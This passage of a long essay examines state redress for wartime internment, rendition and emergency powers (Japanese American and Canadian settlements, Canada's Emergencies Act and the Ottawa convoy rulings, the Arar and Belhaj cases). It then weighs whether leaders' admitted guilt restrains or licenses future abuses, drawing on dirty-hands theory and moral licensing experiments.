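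Congress also passed the law without providing any money for it. The campaigning group NCRR recalls in *Working with the Office of Redress Administration (ORA), 1988 to 1998* that astonishment turned to anger at the news, because so many older people were dying each month. In late 1989 President George H. W. Bush signed a law that guaranteed the funds. By August 1990 officials had 19,000 cases ready, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Restitution Payments Readied for Oldest WW II Internees* (1990). The first payments went out that October, about 48 years after the internment began.

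The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ten Year Program to Compensate Japanese Americans Interned During World War II* (1999) reports 82,219 payments of $20,000, a total of more than $1.6 billion. The programme closed in February 1999, and officials believed they had accounted for almost 99 per cent of possible claimants.

### Who was left out

Only people alive on 10 August 1988 were eligible for payment. If a survivor died after that date, a spouse, child or parent could collect the money, but the family of someone who had died the day before it got nothing. This probably explains most of the gap between the 120,000 people removed and the 82,219 paid. Congress could have paid the estates of the dead, at much greater cost. Waiting until 1988 saved a great deal of money, which gives any government a financial reason to delay.

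The eligibility rules also left out some non-Japanese wives and husbands who had gone to the camps because they would otherwise have lost their families. An interviewee in the oral history archive Densho describes this as "a terrible choice". In 1992 Congress made these spouses and other groups eligible, including some children born after their mothers had left the camps, and raised the fund from $1.25 billion to $1.65 billion.

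During World War II, the United States arranged for Latin American governments, mainly Peru's, to deport more than 2,000 Japanese Latin Americans to American camps. The Civil Liberties Act of 1988, which compensated interned Japanese Americans, covered only citizens and permanent residents. Most of the deportees were neither, because the United States, which had brought them there, had classed them as illegal entrants. After four of them sued, a settlement offered an apology and $5,000 each, with the money to come from whatever remained in the act's fund. The fund could pay only 145 of them before it closed, and almost 400 others who qualified were still waiting.

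Isamu Shibayama was thirteen when the United States took him from Peru, and it later drafted him into its army. He and his brothers rejected the settlement. In 2020, two years after his death, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights found that the United States had violated the brothers' rights.

### Canada's settlement

Canada removed about 22,000 people of Japanese ancestry from its Pacific coast under orders made through its War Measures Act. In some respects it treated them worse than the United States treated Japanese Americans. Officials sold their homes, farms and fishing boats without consent and spent part of the proceeds on their internment. After the war the government shipped nearly 4,000 people to Japan, many of them born in Canada, and barred the others from the coast until 1949.

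On 22 September 1988, six weeks after the American law, Prime Minister Brian Mulroney acknowledged the injustice in the House of Commons. The government agreed to pay C$21,000 to each eligible survivor, C$12 million for the community and C$24 million for a foundation against racism. It also offered to clear the names of people convicted under the wartime orders and to restore citizenship to those it had expelled and to their children.

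Canadian redress relied much less on an official inquiry than American redress did. The National Association of Japanese Canadians, which negotiated the agreement, commissioned its own study from the accountants Price Waterhouse, who put the economic losses at C$443 million in 1986 dollars. The victims thus had to do much of the state's fact-finding, although they also got to negotiate the terms. The most valuable difference from the American plan was the restoration of citizenship, because it returned a status the state had taken away. Neither country paid the families of people who had died before its settlement.

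### Repair written into the statute

Canada's Parliament replaced the War Measures Act the same summer with the Emergencies Act, which divides the work of redress among several bodies before anyone knows who the victims will be. The cabinet must ask Parliament to confirm a declaration, and a public order emergency declaration lapses after thirty days unless the government renews it.

Under the Act, a minister must award "reasonable compensation" to anyone who suffers loss, injury or damage because of emergency measures. Claimants do not have to prove that the measures were unlawful or that an official was careless, but they must sign away the right to sue over the same loss. Officials who act in good faith are not personally liable, though the state may be. In *Little v. Barreme*, by contrast, Captain Little had to pay the shipowners himself and then ask Congress for the money.

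The cabinet must also order an inquiry within sixty days of the end of the emergency, and the report must reach Parliament within 360 days. Japanese Americans waited thirty-eight years for a comparable inquiry. The weakness is that the cabinet appoints the commissioner who will investigate it and sets the inquiry's terms.

### Ottawa, 2022

Canada's government first used the Emergencies Act in 2022. For about three weeks that winter, people protesting against Covid restrictions and the government filled the centre of Ottawa, many in large trucks, and others blocked border crossings. On 14 February, Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency. It banned some assemblies and had banks freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. Banks froze more than 200 accounts before the government revoked the declaration nine days later.

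Under Canada's Emergencies Act, a national emergency must seriously endanger Canadians' lives, health or safety, exceed what a province can handle, and be impossible to deal with effectively under any other Canadian law (CityNews, *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court*, 2026). A public order emergency also requires a threat to national security, which the Act defines in the words of the law governing Canada's intelligence service. That service had concluded that the "Freedom Convoy" protests did not meet the definition. The cabinet thought it could read the definition more broadly, based on legal advice that it refused to show the inquiry.

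Justice Paul Rouleau, who led the inquiry, reported in February 2023 that the government had met the legal standard. He reached this conclusion reluctantly, did not find the factual basis overwhelming, and accepted that reasonable people could disagree. He also criticised how the accounts were frozen, because people who had left the protests had no clear way to get their money back.

The courts disagreed with him about the declaration. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court found that no national emergency had justified it, though he said he might have made the same decision in the ministers' place. The Federal Court of Appeal (2026) upheld his ruling two years later, holding that the government had exceeded its legal authority and infringed the constitutional rights to free expression and to protection from unreasonable search. According to JURIST's *Canada appeals court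 finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026), the unreasonable search finding covered the freezing of accounts and the sharing of account holders' information. The government won on some constitutional points, as its lawyers at McCarthy Tétrault (2026) noted.

The ruling is unusual. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) calls "reflexive deference" the norm when judges in common-law countries review declarations of emergency. The ruling isn't final, because the government sought a further appeal in March and the Supreme Court of Canada agreed at the start of October to hear the case. The government's main complaint, according to Global News' *Supreme Court to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies Act* (2026), is that the lower courts judged the declaration with "the benefit of hindsight" instead of asking whether ministers acted reasonably on what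 they knew.

Jefferson made the same plea for General Wilkinson, and it is fair as far as blame goes. It matters less to somebody who could not pay the rent because a bank had frozen a joint account over a spouse's part in the protest. That person's loss is the same whether or not the ministers were reasonable, and the Act's compensation clause covers both cases. But if the declaration was unlawful, the state also owes the account holder an admission that the government exceeded its powers. Rouleau's report made it easy for ministers to avoid admitting this, and four years later the two branches of the state that have examined the question still disagree.

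### Paying without admitting anything

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, several governments faced claims from people they had abused or helped others abuse. Their responses show how a state's wish to avoid admitting wrongdoing affects redress.

In September 2002 American officials stopped Maher Arar, a Syrian-born Canadian engineer, as he changed planes in New York. They sent him to Syria, where jailers beat him with cables and kept him for most of a year in a cell the size of a grave. In 2006 a Canadian inquiry under Justice Dennis O'Connor reported that it had found no evidence that he had committed any offence. It also found that Canadian police had given the Americans inaccurate information about him, which the Americans had very likely relied on. In January 2007 Canada paid him C$10.5 million and his legal costs. Prime Minister Stephen Harper apologised for "any role Canadian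 officials may have played", wording weaker than the inquiry's findings.

The United States gave Arar no redress. Its courts dismissed his suit, holding that Congress had provided no remedy for such a case. The government also kept him on its watch list, so being cleared in Canada did little for him at the US border.

At the end of 2003, Macedonian officers seized Khaled el-Masri, a German whom the CIA had mistaken for somebody else, and the CIA held him in Afghanistan for about four months. American judges dismissed his case without hearing the facts, because doing so would reveal state secrets. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ordered Macedonia, the junior partner in the operation, to pay him €60,000.

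The United States has sometimes paid without admitting liability. In 2003 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that guards at a Brooklyn jail had slammed immigrant detainees into walls after the September 11 attacks. Six years later the government settled with five of the detainees for $1.26 million. An independent official had published the facts, but no one with authority over the guards accepted responsibility.

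In November 2010 Britain announced confidential settlements with sixteen men who had been held at Guantánamo Bay and had accused British agencies of complicity in their mistreatment. The justice secretary, Kenneth Clarke, told Parliament that the government admitted no culpability and that the men withdrew none of their allegations. He said the alternative was years of costly litigation in which the government might have to reveal secrets to defend itself. An official inquiry was to follow, but the government closed it in 2012 before it had heard from any of the men.

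Perhaps some of these men wanted only money, and they were entitled to choose it, but Abdel Hakim Belhaj wanted an apology. He was a Libyan opponent of Muammar Gaddafi. In 2004, after a tip from British intelligence, the CIA flew him and his pregnant wife, Fatima Boudchar, to Gaddafi's Libya, where he spent six years in prison. In 2013 he offered to drop his lawsuit for an apology and £3, one pound from each defendant. The government fought the case for another five years. In May 2018 it read out in Parliament a letter in which Theresa May, the prime minister, apologised unreservedly and accepted that British actions had contributed to the couple's suffering. Boudchar received £500,000, and Belhaj took no money.

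A defendant that refuses to settle for £3 and an admission plainly objects to the admission. Part of the reason is legal, since an admission can help other claimants and expose officials to prosecution. But Belhaj's offer also shows that compensation and acknowledgement meet different claims. Money can make up for lost earnings and pay for medical care, but it does not show a man's neighbours that he was innocent, or show him that the state knows what it did. A leader who owes both to someone they have wronged still owes the acknowledgement after settling without an admission.

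A government can also fail by apologizing without paying, which costs it nothing. The American apology of 1988 was more believable because Congress attached $1.25 billion to it. *Public Law 100-383* lists among its purposes making American criticism of other countries' human rights abuses "more credible and sincere". That purpose was partly self-interested, but a survivor could still reasonably accept the apology.

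### Property destroyed in an emergency

Governments sometimes neither pay nor apologize for losses they cause in an emergency. In December 1941, as Japanese troops approached Manila, the American army took control of storage depots owned by Caltex and two other oil companies. It used what fuel it could, and on 31 December it blew up the depots and the remaining fuel to keep them from the enemy. After the war the US government paid for the companies' fuel and vehicles but refused to pay for the depots.

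In *United States v. Caltex* (1952) the Supreme Court ruled for the government by seven votes to two. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the state takes private property for public use, but Chief Justice Fred Vinson held that it does not cover every loss in war. The army had destroyed the depots as the enemy advanced, when the companies were about to lose them anyway, rather than using them as it might have used a requisitioned ship. Vinson compared the case to old rulings about fires, under which officials could pull down one house to save a town and owe its owner nothing.

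A private person who damages someone else's property to save their own must pay for it, as the owner of the steamship *Reynolds* did when his crew damaged a dock to save the ship. But an official who destroys a dock to save a whole harbour may owe nothing, even though far more people benefit and could share the cost. Defenders of this exemption argue that officials might hesitate during a fire if each house they pulled down added to the city's bill, and that a government could not pay for every ruin in a world war.

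The first argument is weaker than it looks, because the city, not the fire chief, would pay the bill. Vinson's better point is that the companies would have lost the depots to the Japanese within hours, so the army cost them very little by destroying the depots. That reasoning does not cover a house that the fire would never have reached, or a healthy village that a government seals off to stop an epidemic.

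Justices William O. Douglas and Hugo Black dissented because they thought the public should bear the loss when the government destroys property for the common good. Both men had voted to uphold Korematsu's conviction eight years earlier, and Black had written the opinion. Neither had then asked the public to compensate the people in the camps, although Douglas wrote in his memoirs that the case was always on his conscience.

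### Repair for an act that was right

The removal of Japanese Americans was unjustified from the start, so it cannot show whether a state owes repair for harm caused by a justified act. The Aleuts, who are covered by the same American law, are a closer case. When Japanese forces took two of Alaska's Aleutian Islands in 1942, the military evacuated about 900 Aleuts from other islands. The commission found that officials had done this for the Aleuts' safety, with no sign of racism, and called it "a rational wartime measure".

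The commission recommended compensating the Aleuts even though it considered their evacuation justified. The government had put them in abandoned canneries and gold mines with little medical care, and about one in ten died. Meanwhile, American soldiers looted their houses and churches. Most of the wrong therefore lay in how the government treated the Aleuts after deciding to evacuate them. But the commission also wanted a fund to compensate for damage to their traditional livelihood, which even a well-run evacuation might have caused.

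Congress eventually paid $12,000 to each surviving Aleut evacuee. It recognised that the government had failed to provide reasonable care, but the statute included an apology to Japanese Americans and none to the Aleuts. An apology for the evacuation itself would have been odd, since the government moved the Aleuts out of a war zone for their own protection, but it surely owed them one for the deaths in the camps.

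The hard case is someone the state rightly harms for the sake of others, such as an innocent person in a sealed valley, or a suspect whom the police detain on good evidence that turns out to be wrong. The state owes her money for the same reason it owes Douglas's property owner. She also has a complaint that the property owner may not have, because the state harmed her personally, not just her property, and did so without her consent. An official could truthfully tell her that she had done nothing wrong, that she had a right to be free, and that the state had deliberately breached that right for other people's benefit.

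He could not promise that it would never happen again. The new rule should forbid the act if it was unjustified, as Congress did in 1971 when it banned the detention of citizens without a statute, after a campaign by Japanese Americans. If the act was justified, the state would want to keep the power but make it less harmful by stocking the valley with food and doctors, releasing detainees as soon as they are cleared, or planning the camps before filling them. The Aleuts most needed this second kind of change, because no agency had planned for their care.

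Canada's Emergencies Act comes closest to providing for a person wronged by a justified emergency measure, because she could claim compensation without proving that the emergency was false. But the Act does not require anyone to tell her that she was wronged.

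## Whether admitting guilt restrains the next leader: the arguments

When a leader publicly admits that he wronged a prisoner by having him tortured, later leaders also learn the consequences of giving such an order. They may conclude that the rule against torture still binds them, or that a leader who speaks well about his guilt can break it and stay in office.

### Why guilt might hold a leader back

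One argument for restraint concerns character. In *Politics and Moral Character*, Williams asks what sort of person we should want in office, which he treats as a separate question from which acts are right. Politics sometimes requires disagreeable acts, and some people find them too easy. His central claim is that "only those who are reluctant" to do such things when they are necessary have much chance of refraining when they are not.

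Williams reasons that nobody can simply be disposed to judge correctly every time. People judge partly by habits of feeling, so a minister who has taught himself to tell necessary lies calmly has lost part of what would stop him telling unnecessary ones. Reluctance also helps groups, because a minister can raise a moral objection at a meeting and get a hearing if colleagues expect some hesitation from each other. Williams also thinks reluctance is the correct response to a necessary wrong, because the victim still has a just complaint. This reluctance includes disquiet about the decision itself as well as hesitation before making it, but he does not want leaders to make public displays of penance.

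The argument is plausible, but it is a psychological claim, and "only" is too strong. Most surgeons cut people open without distress and still refuse to perform pointless operations. But surgeons have their patients' consent and colleagues who see the results. A leader who orders torture in secret has neither, so more depends on his own feelings.

Williams also questions the common view that a leader should never order what he would not do himself. He suggests that a politician prepared to torture a prisoner with his own hands might be "far too willing to order it". This is a reason to prefer squeamish leaders, but a squeamish leader can leave the worst part to the interrogator and so feel less reluctance than he should.

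Guilt may also deter leaders from acting too soon. In Hare's argument, as Walzer presents it, guilt makes a man wait until disaster is close and almost certain. A leader who believes he will really be guilty has a more lasting reason to wait than one who only thinks it useful to feel guilty, so Walzer's version should restrain him better than Hare's.

Finally, calling the act wrong may keep it from becoming policy. A government that thinks torture is right in an emergency has good reason to train interrogators and write a manual, while one that regards it as a crime, even a necessary one, would have to excuse each of those preparations separately. This is an advantage, but it creates a problem for the ticking-bomb story. Hall reports Henry Shue's argument that torture is unlikely to produce useful information unless a state has an established practice of it. If Shue is right, a government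 that keeps torture exceptional will probably be bad at it, so the emergency no longer justifies ordering it.

### Why guilt might give permission

A leader who can atone for a wrong by accepting a penalty may start to treat the penalty as a fee, especially if accepting it cleans his hands, as Walzer thinks. Camus's assassins could not abuse this idea because their penalty was death, and a leader who resigns cannot easily repeat the act. But a leader whose only penalty is private suffering stays in power, and he "himself fixes the price he pays", as Walzer complains of Weber's hero. Psychologists call the tendency to allow oneself a wrong after doing or professing something good *moral licensing*, and experiments have tried to measure it.

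The leader may even feel the guilt in advance, lying awake before he gives the order and then taking his sleepless night as proof that he has weighed the matter properly. Hall quotes the writer Ariel Dorfman, who observes that torturers usually see themselves as patriots who get their hands dirty for an ignorant majority and endure "perhaps some sleepless nights". Dorfman offers no data, but his observation is enough to show that anguish and repeated torture can go together.

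Remorse can also earn admiration. If the public recognises a moral politician by his dirty hands, having them counts in his favour. Hall sees "political martyrdom" in theorists' descriptions of these leaders as brave public servants who ruin themselves for everybody else. A politician who wants to seem serious gains more from making a terrible choice than from finding a dull way to avoid it. Publicity may not help, since Williams notes that instant scrutiny in a mildly moralised society encourages hypocrisy.

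Citizens who have learned that good leaders must sometimes do terrible things may also become less vigilant, and may respond to news of an atrocity by asking whether it was done for noble reasons.

Each forgiven breach may become a political precedent, even if not a legal one. Walzer hopes that citizens will deny power and glory to the greatest liars, but he makes an exception for the "lucky few" whose achievements make people forget their lies. An ambitious successor is most likely to study those leaders.

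The change may start with what people are willing to discuss. Williams says that in ordinary politics nobody considers killing an opponent and then decides against it, because even suggesting it would seem outrageous or insane. Once a government has killed someone and the public has forgiven it, the next cabinet can discuss the option, even if everyone present agrees that the earlier killing was wrong. A thought experiment might have a similar effect. Hall notes that Boris Johnson, Theresa May and two other former ministers brought up the ticking bomb when they discussed torture and cruel treatment before the British Parliament's intelligence committee. This shows that the example is used outside academic philosophy, though mentioning it doesn't imply support for torture.

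### Hall's question about the audience

Hall asks who needs to know about dirty hands, and for what purpose, rather than whether the idea is coherent. He takes the question from another essay by Williams, which distinguishes a work's *listeners*, the people it addresses, from its *audience*, the people its author expects to read and learn from it. Machiavelli addressed *The Prince* to a ruler but wrote it for a much wider public. Williams complained that John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* addresses founders who can design a society from nothing, when its real readers are citizens of an existing democracy.

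Arguments about dirty hands seem to address leaders who face terrible decisions, though their readers may be ordinary citizens. Hall argues that the advice is bad for both groups. He limits his case to grave violence and takes no position on grubby conduct such as a deal with a ward boss. He has himself applied the idea of dirty hands to milder cases. In *Political Compromise and Dirty Hands*, he argues that politicians who make a responsible compromise may still leave people with grievances that no explanation can cancel.

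He thinks that responsible leaders and responsible citizens should both resist the advice. This claim is more ambitious than two arguments he declines to make. One is that philosophers should keep quiet about a true theory because wicked leaders could abuse it. The other is that, with so many politicians of poor character in office, it is risky to tell the public that violence can be justified as a lesser evil.

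### Why a responsible leader should resist

Weber is an awkward ally here, because he despised politicians who refuse to use force because they want to save their souls. But he also called vanity the "mortal enemy" of good political conduct. Some politicians simply enjoy power. Others sincerely want to achieve something but also enjoy feeling their hands on "the spokes of the wheel of history", which makes them too ready to act. A mature politician keeps enough distance from himself to notice this. Hall concludes that a leader who could win glory by making a tragic choice is badly placed to judge whether the choice is necessary.

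In *Ordinary Vices* (1984), Judith Shklar observed that people usually excuse the worst public acts as necessary, and she asked how genuine these necessities are. She thought Montaigne and Montesquieu understood that states face real emergencies but also knew how often "princely wilfulness" passed for one.

In a text on the website of the magazine Dissent, Shklar describes putting cruelty first among the vices, with nothing to "excuse or forgive" it. Walzer's leader hopes that a penalty will clean his hands. Someone who took Shklar's words literally could not hope for that, so the prospect of atoning would not tempt him to be cruel.

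Hall then returns to the ticking bomb and imagines security officials asking a leader to authorise torture. They will say, as they always do, that this time it really is necessary. The leader knows that other leaders have believed such advice and committed crimes for nothing, that the officials can only suspect they have the right man, and that torture produces a great deal of false information. Unless most torture in history was necessary, most torturers who thought they were doing their duty were mistaken, and a good leader will try hard not to repeat their mistake.

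Hall also objects to leaving the decision to one person's conscience. Societies create public institutions partly to protect themselves from individuals' bad judgement, and a leader who weighs ends and means in private bypasses those institutions. Hall thinks an honest leader will usually admit that he cannot predict the consequences well enough to justify doing so.

Hall accepts that a leader might recognise all these dangers and still decide that he faces one of the very rare real cases, so he is not an absolutist.

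### Why a responsible citizen should resist

Hall describes liberals as fearing arbitrary power above all and wanting citizens to watch their rulers without cynically concluding that no politician can do any good. Isaiah Berlin thought liberalism depends on limits to what anyone may do to a person, limits so old and familiar that no court or ruler can cancel them. Douglass and Hall (2025), in *Judith Shklar's Ethos of Skeptical Vigilance*, challenge the idea that Shklar had little to say about the character citizens need beyond avoiding cruelty.

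Such citizens will distrust a theory on which good leaders must sometimes do terrible things, partly because their believing it would benefit their rulers. Hall thinks we should want them to distrust it, since their suspicion helps stop rulers abusing power. They might agree that torture would be right in some imaginary case, but this is no reason to judge real officials less strictly.

A defender might say that citizens need the theory after a leader has acted, to tell a justified wrong from a plain crime and decide whether to punish the leader. Hall answers that citizens of real democracies lack the information to do this, because they cannot see the intelligence reports or check whether officials ignored an alternative. The theory might serve citizens of a much more open country, but no such country exists. Hall adds that if the theory's lesson is that democracies should become more open,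 that advice is neither new nor distinctive.

### What defenders can say

The most natural reply is that Hall's responsible leader is the kind defenders have always wanted, and one Williams would recognise. He hates the act, distrusts his advisers and gives way only in the rarest cases.

This narrows the disagreement, but Hall's leader doubts that the act is necessary, while Williams's politician may be quite sure that it is and still find it disagreeable. Williams mostly had lying, broken promises and bullying in mind. A politician can often tell that one of these is necessary, but can hardly ever tell that torture is. So reluctance may be enough restraint for ordinary political wrongs, while for grave ones a leader also needs Hall's doubt about necessity.

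Defenders can also deny that they are giving instructions. Wendt (2026), in *The Conduct of Politics*, writes that political ethics cannot be a "manual for politicians" and more often sketches what good politicians are like. But this does not answer Hall, because people can imitate even a sketch of a good politician. Walzer also thinks that a leader who refuses to commit such crimes may fail in his duties, and the leader could reasonably take that as advice.

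Defending the theory's truth is more promising than defending its use. Wendt discusses radical realists, who argue that we should distrust any belief that helps the powerful keep their power. He replies that showing who benefits from an idea can make it suspect but does not refute it. The same holds for dirty hands. Hall would agree, since he does not claim to refute the theory and advises against thinking in terms of dirty hands because of the theory's effects.

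The best reply compares the theory with its rivals. Leaders claimed necessity long before 1973, and they can do so without mentioning guilt. A leader who follows Nielsen's advice and chooses the lesser evil makes the same uncertain judgement about the bombs, from the same biased reports, and then tells himself he is innocent. Most of Hall's argument from Shklar therefore counts equally against Nielsen's view. Citizens would be worse off without the theory of dirty hands if the public would then accept torture without guilt. Hall's case is much stronger if the public would instead accept no torture at all, but he does not say which he expects.

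Hall also doesn't say what his sceptical leader would owe the prisoner if, after every check, the leader decided that the rare case had come. The theory is most useful in that situation, and Eggert does address it, because on her view duties of repair can follow even from a permissible act. One can insist on these duties without encouraging torture.

A text in the Gifford Archives argues that leaders must act first in an emergency and answer questions later, and that institutions should make them justify themselves against opponents. A court or committee that can demand documents would then judge them, rather than citizens relying on newspapers. Hall is right that the public usually knows too little, but he is too pessimistic if he means that it can never know enough. In Frankfurt, Daschner's note in the police file gave the judges what they needed. But Daschner wrote that note himself, and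 the American commission on the wartime camps reported only after nearly four decades and a search of the government's files. Judging leaders afterwards therefore answers Hall's objection only where they cannot withhold the records.

### A small model

Some invented numbers show how the same guilt can restrain a leader or encourage him. Let *p* be the chance, as the leader sees it, that the emergency is real. Preventing a real catastrophe is worth 10 to him, and *c* is everything that puts him off the act, on the same scale. He acts when

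*p* × 10 > *c*

Suppose that the trouble and risk of breaking the law set *c* at 2. He then acts whenever he thinks the chance is above 0.2. If he also expects guilt worth 2, *c* rises to 4 and he waits until the chance is above 0.4. If he then expects the public to admire his remorse, and values this admiration at 3, *c* falls to 1 and he acts whenever the chance is above 0.1. He is now less careful than if he had never thought about guilt.

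| What the leader expects | *c* | He acts when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Neither guilt nor credit | 2 | 0.2 |
| Guilt worth 2 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Guilt worth 2 and public credit worth 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Guilt worth 2 whether he acts or refuses | 2 | 0.2 |
| No guilt, but credit worth 3 for remorse he fakes | −1 | any level |
| The same faker, facing a penalty worth 5 | 4 | 0.4 |

About six in ten of the weakest alarms the leader acts on are false when his bar is 0.4, and about nine in ten when it is 0.1. But if the admiration were worth only 1, the bar would be 0.3, still higher than with no guilt. Remorse makes him more reckless only when he values the admiration it brings more than he dislikes the guilt.

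The fourth row shows a tension within the theory. Dirty-hands theorists tell the leader that he will be guilty if he gives the order, which makes him more reluctant to give it. Many also tell him that refusing would be a failure of responsibility. If he feels both equally, he is no more reluctant than he was before.

In the fifth row, a leader with no conscience gains from a public that admires remorse, because he gets the credit for remorse without feeling it. He would act on no evidence at all. A penalty that does not depend on his feelings makes him require as much evidence as the leader with a conscience does.

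Vanity affects *p* instead of *c*. Suppose the true chance of an emergency is 0.2, but the leader's wish for a place in history makes him estimate it at 0.5. He will act even if the threshold is the higher one of 0.4, and he may feel terrible about it. More guilt would help only if it made him re-examine the evidence, so an independent adviser would probably do more good here.

The model treats the wrong only as something to weigh against the benefit, but a constraint is also supposed to keep some options from being considered. A leader who would never let his officials propose torture has no threshold for using it that could be raised or lowered. A public that gets used to discussing how much benefit would justify the wrong may produce fewer such leaders.

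Within the model, guilt acts as a restraint when the penalty is real and someone other than the leader sets it. That can be a court, voters who refuse to re-elect him, or a law that makes him answer the prisoner's claims personally. A resignation counts only if he does not soon return to a better job, and a fine that Congress always refunds is hardly a penalty. The public can also withhold the credit.

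The next leader cannot see how much the last one suffered, but he can see whether that leader kept his office, what penalty he faced, whether the prisoner received an answer, and how the newspapers described it.

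## Whether admitting guilt restrains the next leader: the evidence

Nobody can run an experiment on heads of government who have confessed to ordering torture, but psychologists have tested parts of the question on students and online volunteers, usually with small sums of money at stake. Historians can compare governments that admitted a wrong with those that did not.

### Moral licensing

Monin and Miller (2001), in *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice*, began the research on moral licensing with three experiments. In one, some participants first had the chance to choose a woman or an African American for a hypothetical job. They were then more likely to reject a member of the same group for a job that stereotypically suited a man or a white person. In another, participants who had shown they were unprejudiced were more willing to voice a politically incorrect opinion, even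 to an audience that did not know about their earlier behaviour, which suggested that they were reassuring themselves rather than protecting their reputations. A leader who has proved to himself that torture troubles him might also feel free to order it again.

Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing*, combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. At that size, a person who had first done something good would behave worse than a person who had not about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch (2017), in *Moral licensing*, found that the effect varied between cultures and was stronger in Western samples.

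But published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that weaker results were less likely to be published. Kuper and Bott reanalysed the evidence in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* and found that this bias had inflated it. Some of the early experiments were also very small. In one set, people gave less to charity after writing about their own good qualities, but each group had only 14 to 17 members. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* repeated the work with samples of 105, 150 and 940 and did not find the effect.

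Replications of Monin and Miller's hiring experiment have had mixed results. According to Donnelly's *Moral Licensing* (2024), the large project Many Labs 3 replicated their work but found a smaller effect. Qinyu Xiao and colleagues then repeated the experiment online in *Licensing via Credentials* (2024) and found no support for a consistent effect. Reviewers had approved the plan before the team collected any data, so the team could not adjust it to get a better result.

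*Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025), the newest synthesis, offers an explanation for these conflicting results. It covers 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and compares those in which participants were observed with those in which they were not. After correction for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 standard deviations with observation and −0.01 without it. For observed participants, the data were about nine times as likely if licensing exists as if it does not, and for unobserved participants the reverse was true. The comparison is mostly between different experiments, which may differ in other ways, but an effect that depends on observation would explain why many anonymous online replications failed.

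If this is right, a leader gains no licence from suffering in private. The risk comes from public credit, which supports Hall's worry about political martyrdom more than the fear that remorse soothes the conscience. However, these experiments usually begin with a good deed, whereas a leader who confesses to torture has already done something terrible, and the confession is at best a good deed that follows it. Ferguson and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of past moral behavior*, combined 217 results from 31,242 people and found that a good act reliably led to licensing only in studies that measured bad behaviour afterwards. They note that after a bad act, too, people sometimes compensate and sometimes continue to behave badly.

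### Cheating with a donation in view

Before he gives the order, Walzer's leader may expect that he will be able to make amends. Gneezy, Imas and Madarász (2014) studied a small version of this situation in *Conscience Accounting*. In two experiments, people who had made an immoral choice were more likely to give to charity afterwards than people who had not. But people who knew in advance that they could donate behaved worse than people who did not know. An earlier version of the paper also reported that wrongdoers were more likely to give if they could do so soon after the wrong, and explained this by saying that guilt fades. If so, a government that delays redress for decades may be relying on guilt that has already gone.

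Cojoc and Stoian (2012), in *Dishonesty and Charitable Behavior*, found the same increase in cheating but a different reaction to it. They gave 130 subjects at two Californian universities three dice each and asked them to report when they rolled three fives. The sooner subjects reported it, the more likely they were to earn $25 instead of $10, and nobody checked the dice. An honest subject had only about a 31 per cent chance of rolling three fives within the 80 rolls allowed, so the researchers could estimate how many subjects had cheated, though not which ones. About 50 per cent cheated among those who knew from the start that they could later donate to the American Red Cross, compared with 32 per cent among the others.

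In most of the tests, the probability of a difference at least that large, if the groups were equally honest, was between 7 and 10 per cent, so this single experiment provides only weak evidence. The donations were more surprising. Subjects who had expected the chance to give offered about $2 of a $10 prize, while the others offered $4. Even the honest subjects gave less if they had known about the donation beforehand. Cojoc and Stoian infer that the cheats had not planned to relieve their guilt by donating, and that one violation had made them less troubled by the next.

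*Breaking Bad* (Seidel, 2025) describes a preregistered experiment in which one player could mislead another for money, and 75 per cent did. The liars gave no more to charity afterwards than the honest players. They gave significantly more when they donated jointly with a stranger than with the person they had deceived. Seidel suggests that a large gift might have revealed to the victim how much the liar had earned. Governments that settle claims confidentially have a similar reason for keeping compensation private.

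These results are a reason to worry about promising compensation in advance, as Canada's Emergencies Act does. An official who knows that the treasury will compensate an innocent detainee may find it easier to detain her. But the subjects could choose to give nothing, and any gift went to the Red Cross rather than to their victim. Under Ackerman's proposal, security services would have to pay detainees from their own budgets, and the experiments give no reason to think that such a compulsory payment would encourage detention.

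Keeping the rule in people's minds might also help, and Walzer hopes citizens will do this by continuing to argue for it. In a well-known experiment, people who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer problems than people who had listed books, apparently because they cheated less. When several laboratories repeated the experiment, the people who had tried to recall the commandments claimed 0.11 more than those who had listed books, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior*.

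### Guilt-prone prisoners and guilt-prone managers

In *Two Faces of Shame* (2014), June Tangney and colleagues measured how prone 476 inmates were to guilt and shame soon after they entered jail. They interviewed 332 of them a year after release and obtained arrest records for 446. Inmates who were more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend during that year.

The effect of shame was more complicated. Inmates prone to shame often blamed other people for what they had done, which was associated with more reoffending, while shame without such blame was associated with less. A leader who is ashamed of the torture but says his advisers misled him would therefore be more likely to order it again than an ashamed leader who says the order was his own.

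This is more relevant than rolling dice, but it concerns a lasting trait and does not show that confessing makes an inmate less likely to reoffend. People prone to guilt probably also differ from others in many ways. Tangney's questionnaires describe everyday situations, and many of the answers that count as guilt involve wanting to apologise or put things right. This readiness to repair, rather than the painful feeling, may predict better conduct. *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame* criticises the questionnaire research for treating shame as simply harmful, and notes that Tangney and Jeffrey Stuewig themselves thought some shame was better for offenders than no such feeling.

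In *Uneasy Lies the Head That Wears the Crown* (2012), Rebecca Schaumberg and Francis Flynn reported three studies of guilt-prone people as leaders. Observers expected them to lead, groups without an appointed leader tended to see them as leaders, and people who had worked with them rated them as more effective. Schaumberg and Flynn attributed these results to guilt-prone people's stronger sense of responsibility for others.

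That is encouraging for anyone who wants to elect Walzer's scrupulous candidate, but an effective leader is not necessarily a restrained one. A leader who feels strongly responsible for the people in the apartment buildings may be quicker to order the torture, especially since he doesn't feel responsible for the prisoner. These studies also need replicating before anyone relies on them. Replication Index cites a 2026 project in which researchers retested originally significant claims and only about half held up.

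### From the laboratory to a cabinet room

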